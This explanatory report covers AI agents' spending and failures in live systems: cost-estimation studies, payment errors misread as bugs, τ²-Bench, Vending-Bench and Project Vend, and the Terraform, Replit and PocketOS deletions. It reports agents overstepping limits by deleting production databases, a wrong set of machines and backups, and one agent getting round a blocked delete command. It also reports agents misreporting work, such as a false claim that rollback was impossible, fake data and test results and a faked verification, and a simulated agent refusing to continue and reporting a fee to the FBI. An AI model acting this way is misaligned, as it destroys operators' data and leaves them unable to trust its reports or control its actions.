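If agents could estimate costs accurately, they could warn their operators before starting an expensive task. Bai and colleagues tested how well agents could predict their token use on 500 software repairs. The agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but instead of making the repair, it had to estimate how many tokens the repair would take. The researchers compared its estimates with the number of tokens the same model had used when it attempted the repair.

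The estimates were poor. The best correlation with actual use was 0.39, which accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between tasks. That figure was for output tokens, which are easier to predict than input tokens but make up less of the bill. Every model tended to underestimate its use, so an operator who set each task's limit at the agent's own estimate would cut off many normal runs.

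Making an estimate can be expensive too. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate cost about a third as much as the task, and GPT-5.2's cost less than 6 per cent as much. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

The cost of the same task can vary widely from run to run. On average, the most expensive of an agent's four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Human estimates of how long a task will take are only a rough guide to its cost. Of the repairs that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour.

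*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Repeated runs with identical instructions differed in cost by a factor of only 1.34, and the paper describes the distribution of costs as cheaply predictable. The two results are compatible because the range of most runs' costs is easier to predict than the cost of a single run. The range is also more useful for setting a limit. If similar tasks have nearly always cost between $2 and $4, an operator has good reason to check one that reaches $10, whatever the agent predicted.

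Clearer instructions also reduce token use. When the researchers replaced a full specification of a repair with a plain description of the problem, the agents used 29.7 per cent more tokens. The saving is worthwhile but small compared with the losses from a loop that runs all night.

Liu and colleagues studied whether agents spend more sensibly when they can see their remaining budget. Their agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. After each action, a small program called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had used and had left.

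An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6 per cent of questions correctly, at 9.9 cents a question, with a budget of 100 uses for each tool and no tracker. With the tracker and a budget of 10 uses for each tool, it answered 12.8 per cent correctly at 6.8 cents a question. The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the 31.3 per cent saving is useful.

With the same budget of 10 but no tracker, the agent spent only 5.2 cents and answered 10.3 per cent correctly. It had been giving up too early, and the tracker led it to search more by showing the remaining budget. Showing an agent its budget may therefore increase its spending.

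The experiment also did not show whether an agent would stop by itself when the money ran out. The agent could decide how to use its budget for each tool, but the researchers' program ended the run as soon as either budget was used up.

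## Unpaid accounts mistaken for technical faults

Outside an experiment, an agent may keep running after its money runs out. The service rejects the next request, perhaps with an error message that doesn't mention money, and the agent may try to repair a system that is working correctly.

### Why a payment gate looks like a bug

When a program sends a request over the web, the reply includes a three-digit status code. Code 200 means success, and codes beginning with 4 mean the service attributes the problem to the request or its sender. Code 402 means "payment required", but the web standard only reserves it for future use and doesn't define how a reply should give the amount due or the way to pay it. Each service can therefore use 402 as it likes or not at all.

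Many services use a more general code instead. Code 403 means the service understood the request but refuses to carry it out, perhaps because of an unpaid bill, a missing permission or a blocked country. Google Cloud returns 403 with the status "permission denied" when a project's billing is disabled, and lists the specific reason, BILLING_DISABLED, further down the reply. An agent that acts on the status alone may widen its access permissions, which won't restore the service and could make the account less secure.

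HTTP status code 429 means "too many requests", and the usual remedy is to wait and try again. OpenAI has also used it for accounts that have run out of credit, with the words "insufficient quota" in the body of the reply. A program that checks only the code will keep waiting and retrying, but its requests will fail until the account has credit.

Twilio, a company that lets programs send text messages and make calls, has its own, more specific error codes. Its *Common API Error Codes and How to Resolve Them* advises developers to review the exact code and message. This helps, but some messages describe a faulty phone number when the real problem is the type of account.

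| Twilio code | Apparent problem | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21607 | The sender's number is not valid | A trial account is sending from a number other than its trial or test number |
| 21212 | The sender's number is not valid | The number lacks a country code, or a trial account is using a business name as the sender |
| 21608 | The recipient's number is not verified | The account is on trial, or has no approved compliance profile |
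| 21408 | The destination is not permitted | The operator has not enabled that country, or regulations block the message |
| 63038 | The account has reached its daily limit | A trial account has sent its 50 messages for the day |

Error 21607 is the most misleading. The 2024 version of Twilio's *The 'from' phone number must be the sandbox phone number* gives the error as "not a valid, SMS-capable Twilio number", then explains that upgrading the account removes the restriction. An agent that sees only the error would reasonably check the number first. That might be the right first step for error 21212. Twilio's *Error 21212 Invalid From Number When Sending an Outbound Text* lists both bad formatting, which is a fault in the code, and a trial restriction, which no code change can lift, as possible causes.

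Trial limits are also easy to miss because the first test usually succeeds. According to Twilio's *Invalid To phone number for Trial mode*, Twilio automatically verifies only the number the customer used to sign up. A developer who tests the program on that phone receives the message, and the limit appears only when somebody else uses the program. Other limits may produce no error. Trial accounts can't receive texts from short codes, the five- or six-digit numbers that many businesses use, so a program waiting for such a text may never receive it.

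### An invented example

The owner of a climbing gym asks an agent to make her booking page verify customers' phone numbers by texting them a code. She has opened a Twilio trial account with her own phone and gives the agent the key. The agent writes the program and sends a test code to her phone. When the code arrives, the agent reports that verification works.

The first customer gets no code because Twilio refused the message with error 21608. The agent's program discards the error number and records only "could not send message". The agent guesses that the customer's phone number lacked a country code, rewrites the part that formats phone numbers and tests it with a message to the owner's phone. The message arrives, so the agent reports that the fault is fixed.

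The next customer gets no code either. The agent replaces the software library that contacts Twilio, then adds automatic retries, and each new version passes the same test. It then writes a more thorough test that sends dozens of messages to the owner's phone, which uses up the daily limit of 50, so even she receives nothing. The agent treats this as a bug in its latest change and restores the previous version, which also fails. The next day her phone receives messages again, so the fault appears to come and go.

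The first version of the program could already send messages. Every rewrite passed because the agent tested it on the one number that would have worked anyway. Each rewrite made the conversation longer and the next model call more expensive, and the gym ended up with a more complicated program than it needed.

### Checking the account before the code

An agent can avoid most of this by checking possible causes in a fixed order whenever a service refuses a request without a clear explanation:

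1. Account status: whether the account is active, on trial, suspended or closed, and whether a bill is overdue.
2. Quota: whether it has used up its balance or reached a daily or monthly limit.
3. Permissions: whether the key allows the action, and whether the operator has enabled the country or service involved.
4. Code: whether the request itself is wrong.

In the gym's case, the first check would have shown that it had a trial account. The agent could then have tested whether this was the cause by sending the same message to two phones, one verified and one not. If only the verified phone received it, the program could send messages and the account restriction was probably the cause.

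By default, the agent should run the first three checks before examining the code, because they are quick, change nothing and affect how it interprets later tests. If a check costs one cent and an unnecessary debugging session costs $5, the check saves money on average if the account causes more than one in 500 unexplained refusals. But if the error identifies a specific fault, such as a missing country code, the agent should fix that first.

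The third thing to check is permissions, because a permissions error can look like an unpaid account. *Twilio Error 21408*, from the messaging software vendor Courier, explains that new accounts can message only their verified home country. The operator can usually enable another country in the settings, with immediate effect. Upgrading the account to fix this error could cost money without solving the problem.

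The agent can make these checks only if its key lets it see the account. An operator who has sensibly limited the key to sending messages could add read-only access to the account's status and balance, which wouldn't increase how much the agent can spend.

### Why paying is a separate decision

Finding that a service has stopped at a payment gate doesn't give an agent authority to pay, even if paying is the obvious next step. The gym owner may prefer to use email, which costs her nothing extra, or to drop verification altogether.

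Upgrading also removes a safeguard. The trial account limits a faulty program to 50 messages a day, all to numbers the owner has verified. On a paid account, the program can message strangers and spend at least the whole balance.

Payment alone may not resolve the error. According to Twilio's *Upgrade and create an approved primary compliance profile to reach unverified numbers*, an account needs both an upgrade and an approved profile to message unverified numbers. Another version of the page, *The 'to' phone number provided is not yet verified for this account*, mentions only the upgrade. An agent that relied on that version could buy the upgrade, receive the same error and go back to debugging.

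The agent should therefore stop and tell the operator what the service refused, how much it costs to continue, whether the charge recurs, and what else paying would allow the account to do. Some newer payment systems let agents pay when a service requires it, but the operator still has to decide which services they may pay for.

### What a telecom account charges for

An operator who upgrades a telecom account takes on several kinds of charges, including monthly rent for phone numbers. The provider charges rent on each number until the customer gives it up, even if nobody uses it. An agent that rents a new number whenever a message fails could easily leave a dozen unused numbers on the account. At an assumed $1 a month each, they would cost $144 a year, which is small enough to go unnoticed.

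Providers also charge for each segment of a text message. A segment holds 160 characters of ordinary text, but only 70 if the message contains an emoji, because the emoji changes the encoding of the whole message. When a message needs more than one segment, each holds slightly fewer characters because some space is used to join the parts. If an agent adds a smiling face to a 150-character reminder, the reminder takes three segments instead of one. At one cent a segment, 10,000 reminders would cost $300 instead of $100.

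A business generally has to register before sending texts in the United States. Twilio's *Toll-Free Verification and Developers* warns that toll-free numbers are not for hobbyists. It suggests that a developer without a business consider upgrading to a paid account, getting a local number and registering as a sole proprietor. Registration establishes who the sender is, so an agent can't complete it honestly without facts from the operator. Payment alone is also not enough, because a fully paid account may still be waiting for its registration to be approved.

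The most dangerous charge comes from artificially inflated traffic, also known as SMS pumping. A fraudster enters thousands of phone numbers into a website's verification form, and the site pays to text a code to each one. The numbers belong to a phone network that shares its revenue with the fraudster. The victim loses money, as in a denial-of-wallet attack, but the attacker also receives some of it. A fraudster who requests 20 codes a minute, at 10 cents each, will run up $5,760 in charges over 48 hours if no one intervenes.

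Careless debugging can make this fraud easier. Suppose the climbing gym's agent got rid of error 21408 by allowing messages to every country, and also let the program retry each message five times. The fraudster could then choose the most expensive destinations, and some numbers might receive several paid messages per request. A local gym could instead send only to its own country and limit how many codes each visitor can request. The country limit would also block the occasional climber with a foreign number, who could still book by phone.

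### Can an agent find an overdue bill?

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this problem in a simulated phone company. The agent works in customer support, and a second language model plays a customer whose phone doesn't work. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, and the customer has 30 for a simulated phone, such as reading the status bar or reseating the SIM card. Neither can use the other's tools, so the agent has to ask the customer to check things and try repairs. The researchers call this "dual control".

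This company can suspend a line because of an overdue bill or an expired contract, and the phone then loses service, just as it does in airplane mode. To restore a line with an overdue bill, the agent checks that the bill is overdue and how much the customer owes, then sends a payment request. If the customer accepts the request and pays, the agent confirms that the bill's status has changed to "paid" and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone. If the contract has expired, the agent is not allowed to lift the suspension, even after the customer has paid every bill.

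The company's support manual lists line suspension last among the causes of lost service, after airplane mode, SIM problems and network settings. Checking the phone first makes some sense, because turning off airplane mode takes seconds. But the agent has to identify the customer before giving technical support, so it is already looking at the company's records and could check the line at the same time. In one published run where the agent controlled both the company's systems and the customer's phone, it looked up the line before it checked the phone.

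A program scores each task only from the final state of the simulation, for example by checking whether the phone has service. The score therefore doesn't reflect unnecessary troubleshooting. An agent that makes the customer reseat the SIM card and reset the network settings before it looks at the bill gets the same mark as one that looks at the bill first, as long as both restore service.

The researchers combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 possible tasks and used 114 of them, running each four times. At launch, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34 per cent of the time, o4-mini 42 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49 per cent. Much of the difficulty was in guiding the customer. When the agent also controlled the phone, GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. The simulated customer made the task impossible in 3 of the 50 conversations the researchers reviewed.

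Newer models have since surpassed those scores. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent ranking, lists two models, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, at 99.1 per cent, equivalent to one failure in 114 tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because Sierra, the company behind the original test, corrected faults in the telecom tasks for its successor, *τ³-Bench*. Developers could also have trained newer models on the published tasks. Still, a suspended line no longer seems to be a hard problem for an agent whose manual mentions it.

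Agents do much worse when they have to find the right procedure themselves. τ³-Bench adds a simulated bank with 698 internal documents, and the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25 per cent of the tasks. Success rose only to about 40 per cent even when the researchers supplied the right documents. Sierra later reported 37.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, which had to search for the documents itself. An agent debugging a cloud account often faces a similar problem, because the explanation of an error may be in the provider's documentation but not in the agent's instructions.

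More debugging doesn't necessarily help. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* tests how well models find the causes of failures in computer systems, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47 per cent. Some models took nearly three times as many turns as others, but longer runs weren't more accurate. The test doesn't involve unpaid bills, and neither it nor the Sierra tests measured how much time agents or people lose to payment gates.

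### A daily fee reported to the FBI

An agent can also misunderstand an account that is working normally. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to email suppliers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten consecutive days.

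The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one person who tried the task. But its shortest run went wrong within about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales would end the business, though it had enough money to pay the fee for more than 200 days.

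The agent searched for a support team that didn't exist, then sent emails announcing that the business had closed. The emails did not close it, and the simulation kept charging $2 a day. The agent treated the fee as unauthorised and wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the program prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business was dead. In one message, it said that $24 of the original $500 had been stolen and the other $476 was still "under attack".

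The fee was good evidence that the business was still open. An agent less sure of the closure could have used the fee to correct the mistake, just as an unexpected server charge can reveal a machine that should have been shut down.

Other models made similar mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro still had about half its starting balance when it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, before a delivery arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping $272.50 without sending the goods. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice.

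Backlund and Petersson trace most such failures to the same small error. The agent tries to stock goods on the morning of their expected delivery date, although they may arrive later that day. When the attempt fails, the agent looks for an elaborate explanation instead of waiting or checking again. The climbing gym's agent makes a similar mistake when it keeps rewriting its program without checking the account.

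A full memory doesn't seem to explain the failures. Across nine models, the day the memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, but several kept selling for weeks after their memories filled up.

These models are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the test, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

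This is a great improvement on an agent that stops trading after 18 days, but a final balance can hide many bad decisions. An agent could waste a week on an imaginary fault and still make a healthy profit over the year. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test covering several sites, makes the same criticism of measuring only the outcome.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named the agent Claudius. In the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, they told Claudius to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

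Claudius, the shopkeeping AI in Anthropic's Project Vend, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, for much less than they had cost. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*, Claudius also invented a Venmo account. Customers who tried to pay into such an account might well have blamed the app or their bank, when the shop had given them the wrong details.

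Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but the company expected better tools and models to fix most of the failures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) described a second phase, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable. However, people could still manipulate it, and it still ran into legal problems.

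In a separate trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, an agent with a starting balance of $1,000 ruined the business by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. A second agent acted as chief executive, but this evidently didn't prevent the purchases. The first agent didn't need a technical fault or a stolen key to make them, because it had the money and permission to spend it.

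Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Vending Times, April 2026) reported the opening of Andon Market, a shop run by an agent called Luna. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Fortune notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. They should therefore still be paid if Luna runs the shop badly.

The company also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a shelf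 labelled "Hall of Shame".

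## A missing Terraform record and a deleted course platform

An agent's mistakes on live computer systems can be much harder to undo than the Stockholm café's tomato surplus. On the night of 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the servers and database behind an online course platform, along with every backup that its operator, Alexey Grigorev, could find. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources, with the wrong copy of the file that lists what Terraform manages. Grigorev describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and adds some details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

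### How Terraform decides what to create and delete

An engineer can set up a server by clicking through a provider's website, but it is hard to repeat exactly the same steps a year later. With infrastructure as code, the engineer writes a description of the servers, databases and networks the system needs, and a tool creates them. The DN42 agent gave AWS's CloudFormation a description of this kind, called a template. HashiCorp's Terraform does a similar job for many cloud providers, and its users call the description a configuration.

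Terraform also needs a state file, which links each item in the configuration to a real resource. If the configuration defines a database named "courses", the state file records the identifier of the actual database on AWS. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes used labels attached to the resources instead, but not every resource or provider supports labels.

HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes three basic commands. "Plan" looks up the resources in the state file, compares them with the configuration, and lists the changes needed to make them match, without making any. "Apply" makes those changes. "Destroy" uses the state file to find every resource that Terraform manages from the current folder, then deletes them all. Apply and destroy require confirmation unless the user has turned this off.

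Terraform does not search the account for resources missing from its state file. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, `terraform apply` creates anything in the configuration that the state file doesn't connect to a real resource, and destroys anything the state file lists but the configuration no longer includes.

Suppose a village library's book-reservation site runs on a server, a database and a load balancer. The configuration never changes, but the effect of each command depends on which state file is in the folder.

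| State file lists | What exists | Effect of apply | Effect of destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three originals | Three originals | Changes nothing | Deletes the originals |
| Nothing | Three originals | Creates three duplicates | Deletes nothing |
| The three duplicates | Originals and duplicates | Changes nothing | Deletes the duplicates |
| The three originals again | Originals and duplicates | Changes nothing | Deletes the originals and leaves the duplicates |

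With an empty state file, Terraform tries to create all three resources again, although the originals are still running. Some of these requests may fail because certain resources need unique names. The new database contains no reservations. Once the state file lists only the duplicates, `terraform destroy` is a convenient way to remove them. But if somebody restores the original file first, the same command deletes the real site and leaves the library paying for an empty copy.

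By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where the user runs it, and HashiCorp's *State* warns that users risk losing it this way. An engineer who copies only the configuration to a new computer starts with no state file.

### From a new laptop to an empty account

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and related subjects. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He wanted to move another site, AI Shipping Labs, from the hosting service GitHub Pages to AWS, and gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

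The agent advised him to keep the new site separate. He decided instead to add it to the course platform's Terraform configuration so the two could share a private network and a bastion host, a machine administrators use to reach the others on that network.

He began at about 10 pm. He had recently changed laptops and thought the state file was in S3, AWS's storage service, but it was still on the old laptop. The agent's plan should have contained five or six new resources but contained about a hundred. He told Rootly that he had switched off the agent's permission requests, so it began to apply the plan while he was still taking this in. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent correctly explained that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

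Terraform had already created some duplicate resources. Grigorev told the agent to delete only those, to leave production (the live system that students were using) alone, and to show him the list first. The agent identified the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and started deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev packed the Terraform folder on his old computer into an archive, copied it to the new one and told the agent where it was, so that it could compare the new resources with the old. He wrongly thought the clean-up had finished.

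The agent unpacked the archive without Grigorev noticing. Unpacking it replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletions and would run Terraform's destroy command instead, saying this would be simpler because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it go ahead. At about 11 pm he found that the course website was down.

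This was the situation in the last row of the table. Terraform deleted the network, servers, load balancers, bastion host and database. Any duplicates the agent had not yet removed were missing from the older state file, so the command would have left them running.

### Twenty-four hours without a database

Grigorev did not panic at first, because AWS backed up the database at 2 am every night. The database service's event log showed that the latest backup had run, but the backup itself was gone.

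By default, AWS removes a database's automated backups as soon as it deletes the database, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Terraform has the same default. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, engineers at the software company GitLab asked to change this setting in their own systems so that they could recover if Terraform deleted a database by mistake. AWS keeps snapshots that customers make manually, and a final snapshot if they request one at deletion, but Grigorev found none.

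AWS's technical reference describes the deleted backups as unrecoverable. But AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* tells customers to contact support immediately after an accidental deletion, because recovery might be possible for up to six days.

Grigorev's support plan did not let him report a technical fault, so he upgraded it at about midnight. AWS replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see. AWS engineers made it available to him the following night. He then recreated the database from it, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

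In case the loss was permanent, he had been working out how to rebuild the records of the course then in progress, but he could not have rebuilt those of the older courses. The recovery depended on a hidden copy that AWS happened to keep but does not guarantee.

### A saving of $5 to $10 a month

Grigorev estimated that sharing the network and bastion host would save him $5 to $10 a month. The faster support added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill, though he does not give the dollar amount.

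He told Rootly that he had bought "Business Plus", presumably the plan that AWS sells as Business Support+, which starts at $29 a month. A month of support therefore cost at least as much as he would have saved in about three to six months of sharing. A year would cost at least $348, though AWS requires a commitment of only 30 days. These figures don't include his sleepless night or the students' day without the platform.

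Grigorev could probably have kept most of the saving by sharing the network without sharing the state file, which created the risk. HashiCorp describes a way for one Terraform project to read selected details, such as a network's identity, from another project's state file. The new site could therefore have used the existing network from its own project, and a destroy command there would not have listed the course platform. He has since given the new site a separate project.

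### Whose mistake was it?

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote, and much of it was. He rejected the agent's advice, switched off its permission requests, and pointed it to the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished. He also could have stopped the destroy command but didn't.

But the agent also made a serious mistake. It had unpacked the older state file itself, so it had enough information to work out that destroy would now delete the live platform. Grigorev had asked to see a list before any deletions, but in his two accounts he mentions neither a list nor a warning. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run destroy.

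Grigorev had agreed to the command because he thought it would delete duplicates. He knew which command the agent was about to run but was wrong about what it would delete, so in that sense he consented to much less than the agent did.

The default settings made the mistake worse. AWS turns on deletion protection by default for databases that customers create through its website. According to OpenFabr's documentation, the setting is off for databases created with Terraform unless the configuration turns it on. This seems backwards, since a Terraform user can delete everything with one command, while a website user has to select the database and type "delete me".

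### What the retellings changed

Several published versions of the story differ from Grigorev's. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that says he "lost 2.5 years of data", but he only lost access to it for about a day.

Nolan (2026) does mention the recovery in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, but she gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop and leaves out the unpacked archive. The missing state file explains only why Terraform created duplicates. If the agent had run destroy before unpacking the archive, the command would have removed those duplicates, as Grigorev expected.

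Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) says that Grigorev uploaded the state file and that the agent then ran destroy so that it could set everything up correctly afterwards. But in Grigorev's account, he supplied an archive for comparison, the agent put the state file in place, and it chose destroy because it couldn't finish the clean-up another way. The article also says that the command wiped both sites, but Grigorev reports losing only the course platform. The other site was still being moved from GitHub Pages.

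These differences affect how an operator would prevent a repeat. Terraform could find and delete the platform because the state file had been preserved, but someone who read only about the laptop might conclude that looking after the state file is enough.

### What each safeguard would have prevented

Grigorev moved the state file to S3, where Terraform can read it from any computer. This would have prevented the problem on 26 February, because the plan would have listed five or six new resources and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. But a mistaken destroy command would still delete everything listed in the file. HashiCorp strongly recommends keeping earlier versions of the state file, which helps if someone damages it but doesn't bring back deleted servers. Terraform can also lock the file so that two people don't change things at once, but that would not have helped an operator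 with one agent.

He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the protected resource, so using it on the database alone would have blocked the whole destroy command and saved the servers too. AWS's protection works whichever tool sends the request, but it covers only the database.

Either setting would have saved the data that night, because the agent was not trying to get around any safeguards. Both are weaker against an agent that tries to get around a refusal. Terraform's setting is part of the database's entry in the configuration, so if the agent deletes the entry, it deletes the protection too, and the next apply removes the database. Anyone with enough access can switch off AWS's protection with a command. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which Codex, blocked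 from using a delete command, wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but a programming agent could easily do this.

A nightly job now exports the latest backup to S3 as files that do not depend on the database or Terraform. These files would not have prevented the outage, but Grigorev could have started restoring the data immediately. A copy made from the 2 am backup would still have lacked the 21 hours of submissions before the deletion. He has also kept everything in one AWS account, so a key with full access could probably delete both the files and the database. S3 now keeps old versions of deleted files, which protects against accidental deletion, but a copy in another account that the agent has no key for would be safer.

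Grigorev admits that he had not fully tested whether he could restore his backups. AWS now runs a restore test every night. At about 3 am, a small program creates a new database from the 2 am backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The system then deletes the previous day's copy. With this system in February, he would have had a working copy ready to start, and would mainly have had to rebuild the servers and network, which he says went fairly quickly.

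The count is a limited test because the program would still get a number if the backup had lost most of its rows. Comparing that number with the previous day's would be better. The routine also deletes a database every night, and a fault that made it delete the wrong one would be disastrous if the live database were unprotected.

The broadest change is that Grigorev now reviews each plan and runs every Terraform command himself. The agent can no longer write files or execute commands. These rules would have interrupted the February incident at three points: the plan for a hundred resources, the unpacking of the archive, and the destroy command. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes a preview, "terraform plan -destroy", that lists what would be deleted without deleting anything. That list would have included the live database. He can also save a plan after reading it, and apply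 will then make exactly those changes even if the configuration has since changed.

Manual review takes time, and the reviewer has to notice one important line in a list that may be long. Grigorev teaches Terraform and still accepted the destroy command as reasonable. He told Rootly that his remaining problem is overconfidence in his own Terraform skills. Reviewing the changes himself does little to correct that.

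Separate AWS accounts for development and production would have depended less on Grigorev's attention. HashiCorp describes this arrangement as common, and Terraform has a setting that restricts it to named accounts to protect live systems. If the agent's key had worked only in a development account, the agent could still have unpacked the older state file and run destroy, but it could not have deleted the course platform. Grigorev would use separate accounts if he had a team, but he considers them too much work for one person.

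## False reports and wrong assumptions in live systems

Grigorev's agent had the wrong copy of Terraform's record of what existed. Even when every tool's records are correct, an agent can create a false deployment state by acting on a wrong assumption about the system or by giving its operator a false report of what it has done. The operator has to catch a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it, but can catch a false report afterwards by checking the result.

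OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document that describes the model's tests and known faults, gives an example of a wrong assumption and one of a false report. In the first, a user had authorised an agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In the second, the agent wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had just inserted the expected answer.

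### Replit: a database the agent said was gone

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an agent from Replit. The company lets people create and host software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change anything, but the agent deleted his live database. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent 11 times to leave the live system alone.

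Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version. The agent said this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked, according to a post of his that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, which says that a rollback includes database changes, so the agent could have looked up the right answer.

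This false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because an operator who believes data is unrecoverable stops trying to recover it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Both are equally bad for an operator during an outage.

According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly invented data and test results. Leo's Lightbulbs says it created about 4,000 fake users to hide the deletion. But in NDTV's account, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. It is therefore unclear why the agent created the fake users, and whether it did so before or after the deletion. Either way, anyone who judged the application by its test results or number of users would have thought it was in better condition than it was.

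Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. The separation should prevent this kind of deletion. None of the changes makes the agent's reports more accurate, but an easy-to-find rollback button makes a false report about rollbacks less dangerous.

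### Why a confession is weak evidence

Many accounts of the incident focus on the agent's apology. The agent said it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". When Lemkin asked for reasons, one of its answers was that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. When asked, it rated the damage 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. The evidence for these statements is much weaker than the evidence for the deletion.

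| Statement | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Replit's chief executive confirmed it |
| A rollback was impossible | False, because Lemkin carried one out |
| The agent invented data and test results | Lemkin's account |
| The agent panicked | Only the agent's own answer |

When an operator asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a reply that fits the conversation so far. The conversation includes the commands the agent ran and their results, so the agent can often report those correctly, and the operator can check its answer against the logs. But the conversation doesn't record the calculations inside the model that led it to choose one command over another. People often explain hasty mistakes by saying "I panicked", and the phrase is common in the text used to train the model. A model that had misread the instruction, or lost track of it in a long conversation,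 could easily have given the same explanation.

How a question is asked also affects an agent's answer. Lemkin was understandably angry, and an agent that has just read several accusations is likely to agree with them. This agent had also just given him a wrong answer about rollbacks, a much easier question than why it had deleted the database.

An agent's confession can still be a useful lead. If the agent says it ignored a rule, the operator can check whether the rule was in its instructions and whether the command broke it. The useful fix is to keep the next agent out of the live database, but an operator who accepts "panic" as the cause may tell that agent to stay calm instead.

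### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent in the programming tool Cursor. The agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the request took nine seconds.

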